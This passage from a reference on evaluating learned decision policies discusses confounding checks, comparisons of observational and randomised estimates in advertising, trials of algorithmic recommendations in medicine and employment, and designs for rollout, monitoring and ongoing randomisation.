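Another possibility is that FQE had not fully adjusted for how ill the patients were. In the clinic example from the start of this reference, doctors gave the drug mostly to severe patients, and the raw recovery rate was 18 points lower with the drug than without it. Subtracting each severity group's average recovery rate changes this difference to +4.8 points. The differences within each group, +20 points for severe patients and −5 for mild ones, stay the same. A large change after subtraction therefore suggests that an estimator has mixed up different kinds of patient. The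 stroke study used 743 characteristics in its prognosis model but only 421 in its policy and FQE models, so the state may have lacked some recorded confounders.

The last possibility is that the prognosis model used information from after baseline. According to the study's appendix, the 421 characteristics were selected from a longer list by removing items such as disability at discharge and length of stay. The prognosis model used the same longer list but removed only the treatment indicators. If that description is literally accurate, the model could have included measurements made after treatment began, and subtracting its predictions would then remove some of any real benefit.

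The drop is therefore good evidence against trusting the original gain, because a change that should have had no effect moved the estimate by more than that gain. It does not establish that the adjusted figure is right. None of the versions accounts for confounders that the registry never recorded.

The statistics that made the gain look secure were weak as well. The p-value came from a test that treated 15 estimates as independent, although they were produced by dividing the same patients into five parts three times. The E-value was 18.37, which seems to rule out all but extreme confounding. Rhee calculated it by converting the gain into a risk ratio, using the exponential of the gain divided by its standard error. This ratio grows as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the gain stays the same. With a smaller standard error, also used in the appendix, the E-value is 302. The gain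 is equivalent to 0.06 points on the seven-level disability scale, which a very small bias could produce.

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist for such studies:

1. Report FQE, and do not rely on the learner's own value estimates.
2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the records.
3. Calculate an E-value.
4. Subtract baseline prognosis from the reward and see whether the gain survives.
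5. Repeat the analysis with other causal methods.
6. Check whether the results are stable across subgroups.

The study's own data strongly support the first step. Across about 450 training runs, the learner's estimates of its policy's gain were 5 to 131 times as large as those from FQE. This is the winner's curse again, since the learner had picked actions whose value its model overestimated. Three widely cited medical studies, including the AI Clinician, had not reported FQE.

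The fourth step is useful if the analyst treats it as a test of the estimator. The analyst keeps the policy fixed and subtracts from the outcome a function of characteristics measured before the first decision, which should leave the estimated gain unchanged. If the gain changes in either direction by more than sampling error, the estimator is at fault.

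## Testing a learned policy against randomised data and putting it into use

Checks on the observational data can expose a faulty estimator, but measuring how far an estimate is from the truth requires an experiment. The largest comparisons of observational estimates with experimental results come from advertising, because platforms can randomise millions of users cheaply. Deciding whether to run an ad campaign is also a small policy learning problem, with only two policies to choose between.

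### How wrong the estimates were in advertising

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, studied 15 campaigns that advertisers ran on Facebook as randomised trials in 2015, each covering between 2 million and 140 million users. Facebook never showed the ads to the control group. People in the test group saw them only if they visited the site and the advertiser won the auction for a space on their screen. To imitate an advertiser without a trial, the researchers ignored the control group and compared test-group users who had seen the ads with those who had not, adjusting for many recorded characteristics.

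In half the campaigns, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three with every method. Most estimates were too high because people who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more, and because the ad auction favours users whom Facebook expects to buy.

The researchers also calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the gap. For some campaigns, the confounder would need more explanatory power than all the recorded characteristics combined. An analyst who chose the sensitivity parameter Γ by dropping one recorded characteristic at a time would probably have set it too low.

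Better data and newer methods did not solve the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the comparison in *Close Enough?* on 663 Facebook experiments, with over 5,000 features per user, including Facebook's own predictions of how likely each user was to respond. They used both a doubly robust method with cross-fitting and propensity score matching. Lift is the percentage by which the ads raised the rate of an outcome among people who saw them.

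| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Doubly robust estimate | Matching estimate | Median error, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

The doubly robust method came closer to the truth than a raw comparison in about four fifths of cases, but its estimates were seldom accurate. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. They argue that overlap holds because chance events, such as a rival advertiser running out of budget, affect who sees an ad. But the auctions use details that Facebook does not keep, so even 5,000 features leave out part of what determined exposure.

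At eBay, the error was large enough to reverse a decision. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, first tested ads that appeared when people searched for eBay by name. When eBay stopped buying them on two search engines, 99.5% of the lost clicks came through free search results instead. The company then switched off its other search ads in a randomised subset of the 210 US media markets. A regression of sales on spending, with controls for market and date, had estimated the return on these ads at over 1,600%. The experimental estimate was −63% (95% interval −124% to −3%), a loss of 63 cents on every dollar. The ads did influence new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers who would have bought anyway.

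### Wrong estimates and wrong decisions

A wrong estimate leads to a wrong decision only when the break-even point lies between the estimate and the true value, as it did for eBay's ads and for hormone therapy's effect on heart disease.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, measured both kinds of error on 2,226 experiments at Meta. They compared two substitutes for an experiment. One, last-click attribution, credits an ad with every conversion (a purchase or other target action) that follows a click on it within seven days. The other, a model trained on other campaigns' experiments, predicts a campaign's effect from features such as its budget and click rate. A campaign counts as a success if it produces enough extra conversions per dollar.

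| Method | Variation in true effects explained | Decisions that differ from the experiment's |
|---|---|---|
| Last-click attribution | 19% | 12–20% |
| Model trained on experiments | 88% | 8–12% |

Last-click attribution is a very poor measure of a campaign's effect, yet it leads to the same decision as the experiment at least 80% of the time. It often approves failing campaigns but seldom rejects good ones. The agreement rate gives every campaign equal weight, so it does not show how much money the mistakes would cost.

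Decisions that depend on ranking can fare worse. Confounding sometimes preserves a ranking, but it did not in the 663 experiments. Gordon and colleagues sorted the campaigns into ten groups, from lowest to highest true lift. For final steps such as purchases, the second-lowest group had a median true lift of 0.2% and a median doubly robust estimate of 29%. In the eighth group, the median true lift was 29% and the median estimate was 27%. An advertiser who could fund only some of these campaigns could hardly have told the two groups apart from the estimates.

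### Trials of learned policies

Randomised trials of policies learned from observational records are still rare in 2026, and the few that exist leave the main question mostly open.

One of the earliest trials took place in Swiss employment offices. The government piloted software that predicted how each unemployed person would do after each available training or work programme, and recommended the one with the best predicted result. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) evaluated the pilot, which gave the software to a random half of the caseworkers. The pilot covered 35,390 jobseekers, according to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*. The caseworkers kept full discretion and largely ignored the recommendations. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering advice, and provides little evidence about whether the advice was good.

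A second Swiss trial concerns GeoMatch, an algorithm that recommends where to settle refugees. From tests on past data, its developers at the Immigration Policy Lab (2019) forecast that it could raise employment by 40–70% in the United States and Switzerland. The Swiss records are unusually good for such tests because officials normally allocate people to cantons at random, according to AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration*. Since 2020, according to Stanford, about half the asylum seekers in the pilot have received a GeoMatch recommendation, while the rest follow the usual route. The aim is to improve employment after three years, and such slow outcomes are one reason why trials of this kind are scarce. Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* counts over 1,000 families in the pilot and describes the outcomes as not yet ready to analyse.

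Blood sugar responds within days, so insulin dosing is easier to test. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a trial of a learned policy in 16 patients. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but the trial had no control group, and ordinary hospital care might have lowered it too. A review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, covers a stronger trial of a different machine-learning system. Over five days, patients whose doses came from the system spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses senior specialists chose. The difference of 2.7 percentage points has a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. This is good evidence that the system can stand in for a specialist over a few days, but not that it improves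 on specialists, since a system that merely copied them would pass the same test.

### Why outcomes under matching care are not evidence

Without a trial, researchers often compare patients whose past care matched the learned policy with patients whose care did not. They treat better outcomes in the first group as evidence for the policy.

Comparing patients whose care matched a learned policy with those whose care did not can make a harmful policy look good. In the clinic with unrecorded severity, the learned policy treats no one, and patients whose care matched it recovered 20 percentage points more often than the others. They did better because most of them were mild cases, and adopting the policy would lower recovery from 60% to 55%.

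Sequential decisions add another source of bias. Suppose a policy recommends a low dose every day, but doctors raise the dose when a patient gets worse. The patients who stay on the low dose throughout are then mostly those who never got worse, even if the dose has no effect.

*Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* reports an association between better outcomes and care that matched a policy for choosing the intensity of herbal prescriptions. The researchers warn that matching care may only indicate that patients were better managed in other ways. Adjusting or weighting for recorded characteristics turns the comparison into ordinary off-policy evaluation, which needs both overlap and unconfoundedness.

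Analysts can make the same mistake in a randomised trial. If they keep only the patients whose doctors followed the recommendation, they lose the protection of randomisation. They must compare everyone assigned to the policy with everyone assigned to current practice.

### Silent running

An organisation can start by running the policy on live data and storing its recommendations, while staff continue to make decisions without using them.

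Silent running reveals practical faults that don't show up in the training records. For example, the archive may list a laboratory result under the time the blood was taken, even though the result reached the ward three hours later. Silent running also shows how often the policy's recommendations differ from staff decisions, and how often it makes recommendations for patients whom the records barely cover.

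The AI Clinician, the sepsis system described earlier, went through a stage like this. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a "passive evaluation" at two sites with an estimated enrolment of 15. Researchers can also ask experts whether the recommendations look sensible. A study registered by the University of Pennsylvania, with a target of 350 clinicians (Syfrah, 2025), shows each clinician eight written cases of sepsis and lung failure. Four cases include the treatment a clinician gave, and the other four include the treatment an AI system recommends. The participants rate each treatment's safety and guess where it came from.

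Neither silent running nor expert review can show that patients would do better under the policy. Outcomes during silent running still depend on the staff's decisions, and experts may find a recommendation plausible because they share the mistake behind it.

### Randomising between the policy and current practice

The simplest trial randomly assigns each person to the policy or to current practice and compares average outcomes. The difference estimates the policy's gain in value, and hidden confounding in the old records cannot bias it.

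Randomising individuals doesn't work well if the same doctor treats both groups, because the doctor may carry the policy's advice over to patients in the other group. The alternative is to randomise doctors or whole sites, which takes more patients. If each doctor contributes m patients, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients of the same doctor. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the trial needs twice as many patients.

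Much of the cost of such a trial comes from people for whom the policy and the staff would do the same thing. Assignment cannot change their treatment, so they add noise and no information about the difference. Let q be the share of people for whom the two disagree, d the average effect of following the policy for those people, and σ² the variance of the outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs a total of about

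N = 31.4 · σ² / Δ²

people. If the trial randomises everyone, Δ is q · d, because the effect is diluted by all the cases of agreement. If it randomises only where the two disagree, Δ is d. If the variance is similar in both trials, the number of people to randomise therefore falls by a factor of q².

In the severity clinic, the learned policy treats no one and the doctors treat half the patients. In a trial of everyone, 55% would recover under the policy and 60% under the doctors. Detecting that 5-point difference takes about 3,060 patients. The clinic could instead let the doctors decide first and randomise only the patients they would treat, giving half of them the drug. Of these patients, 50% would recover with the drug and 40% without it. Detecting that 10-point difference takes about 770 patients, whom the clinic would find by screening about 1,540. If the policy and the doctors disagreed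 about only 10% of patients, this design would randomise a hundredth as many patients as a trial of everyone and screen a tenth as many.

The design requires staff to record their intended decision before they see the recommendation. It also misses any effect of the policy on the other patients, for instance if the software speeds up decisions or distracts staff.

When a resource is scarce, the two groups are harder to separate. If a health programme can afford 100 home visits and gives them to the people with the highest scores, whether one person gets a visit depends on who else is in the group. In *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023) deal with this after the trial by looking for participants in different groups who could have swapped places without changing who got a visit. The outcomes of the swapped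 trial are already known, so the analyst can average over all such swaps. This removes much of the noise from people whom both policies treat alike and leaves the estimate unbiased. In tests, it cut the error by up to about 70%.

### Introducing the policy in stages

A policy that succeeds in a trial at a few sites may perform differently at others. An organisation can extend the policy to more sites in a random order and compare the sites using it with those still waiting. It should write down in advance which results would make it pause or withdraw the policy, and who has the authority to do so.

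Checking results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a policy has no effect and analysts test for one at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of patients, they will find at least one "significant" difference about 14% of the time. Requiring a significance level of about 1.6% at each check reduces that chance to 5%. An organisation may reasonably accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit, since stopping a harmless policy usually does less harm than continuing a harmful one.

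Small first stages detect only common harms. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

### What goes wrong after launch

A policy can take an action far more often than anyone did before. In one of the earlier clinics, only about five of 1,000 records were of mild patients who had received the drug. If that clinic treated everyone, it would give the drug to 500 mild patients among the next 1,000, and about 50 more of them would die than without it. The software can prevent this by leaving the decision to staff whenever a patient is outside the group the records cover.

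Predictions can also become less accurate as the world changes. In the Meta experiments, Gordon and colleagues trained one model on campaigns from 2019 and another on campaigns from 2020, then used both to predict the effects of other 2020 campaigns. The model trained on 2020 data explained 81% of the variation, and the older one explained 60%. The share explained fell by 25 percentage points when they used a model trained without travel companies to predict the effects of those companies' campaigns.

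Monitoring the inputs catches some of these changes, such as a laboratory switching units or a new kind of patient arriving. But the effect of an action can change while the inputs stay the same. If a hospital starts giving all patients a better standard treatment, an additional drug may become useless even though patients look the same on arrival. Only continuing to compare people who do and don't get the drug would show this.

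Staff may also override the policy more often for some patients than for others. In the clinic where the drug helps the half of patients with an unrecorded trait and harms the rest, the learned policy treats everyone, and 45% of patients would recover if staff always followed it. If doctors instead recognised the trait and withheld the drug from 80% of the patients who lack it, 57% would recover, compared with 55% under the doctors' original decisions.

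This clinic's records would be very misleading. When doctors followed the policy, 62% of patients recovered, compared with 50% when they overrode it. A manager who saw these numbers might forbid overrides and so lower recovery from 57% to 45%. Elsewhere, overrides may do harm, for example if staff withhold a useful treatment from patients they find difficult. To find out whether overrides help or harm, the organisation can randomise whether staff may override the policy in cases where they want to and both options are safe.

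### Keeping some decisions random

Suppose the clinic from the section on missing overlap adopts the best policy there, which is to treat only severe patients, and staff always follow it. The new records will then include no treated mild patients and no untreated severe patients, so the clinic can use them to estimate the value of this policy but no other. If the drug improves or the patients change, the clinic cannot learn from these records that it should change its policy.

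Doctors' overrides would bring back some variation in treatment, but it would depend on reasons they didn't record, so hidden confounding would replace the missing overlap. Automatic systems can create hidden confounding too. Fernández-Loría and Provost observe that businesses often design systems that confound the data they produce, for example by showing ads to likely buyers. If the company does not keep the system's inputs, as with Facebook's auctions, later analysts cannot adjust for them.

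The remedy is to randomise a small share of decisions permanently. If the software picks one of two actions by coin toss for a share ε of patients and follows the policy for the rest, each action has a propensity of at least ε/2. The software must store the propensity of the chosen action with each decision, because future estimates will depend on it.

With ε = 10% and 10,000 patients, half of them mild, the coin gives the drug to 250 mild patients and withholds it from 250 severe ones. The drug raises deaths by 10 points among mild patients and lowers them by 20 among severe ones, so this causes 25 + 50 = 75 additional deaths. It also lets the clinic estimate the drug's effect on mild patients with a standard error of 3 points. With ε = 1%, the additional deaths fall to between seven and eight, but the standard error rises to 9 points. Both the number of additional deaths and the precision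 depend mainly on how many patients get the action that the policy advises against, so the clinic cannot learn much about a harmful action without harming patients.

Randomisation is defensible where informed experts disagree about which action is better and neither is known to be unsafe for the patient. A hospital that knows a drug saves a fifth of severe patients could not justify withholding it from them. Medical uses also need ethical review and, in most cases, the patients' consent. Someone has to revisit the list of permitted choices as evidence accumulates, because a question that was open at launch may be settled a year later.

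Where places are limited, a lottery among people close to the cut-off is often easier to accept. If the policy ranks applicants for 100 places on a training course, those ranked 90th to 110th probably have almost the same expected benefit, so a draw among them reduces the total benefit very little. But the lottery preserves overlap only near the cut-off, so the organisation would still learn nothing about applicants at the bottom of the list.

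Randomising is much cheaper in advertising, where the main loss is the sales that the withheld ads would have produced. Gordon and colleagues suggest that platforms continuously run small experiments in the background, concentrating on the kinds of campaign they have little data on. In their tests, a model trained on 50 experiments explained 37% of the variation in effects, compared with 72% for one trained on 400 and 81% for one trained on 1,600. In *Here's a Cost-Effective Way to Tell If Your Digital Ads Are Working*, Waikar reports that Zettelmeyer advises advertisers to run randomised experiments some of the time rather than all the time.

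Mate and colleagues note that governments and health systems rarely build explicit randomisation into the policies they deploy. If they later want to revise a policy that lacks it, they will have to run a new trial or rely on records from before the policy began.
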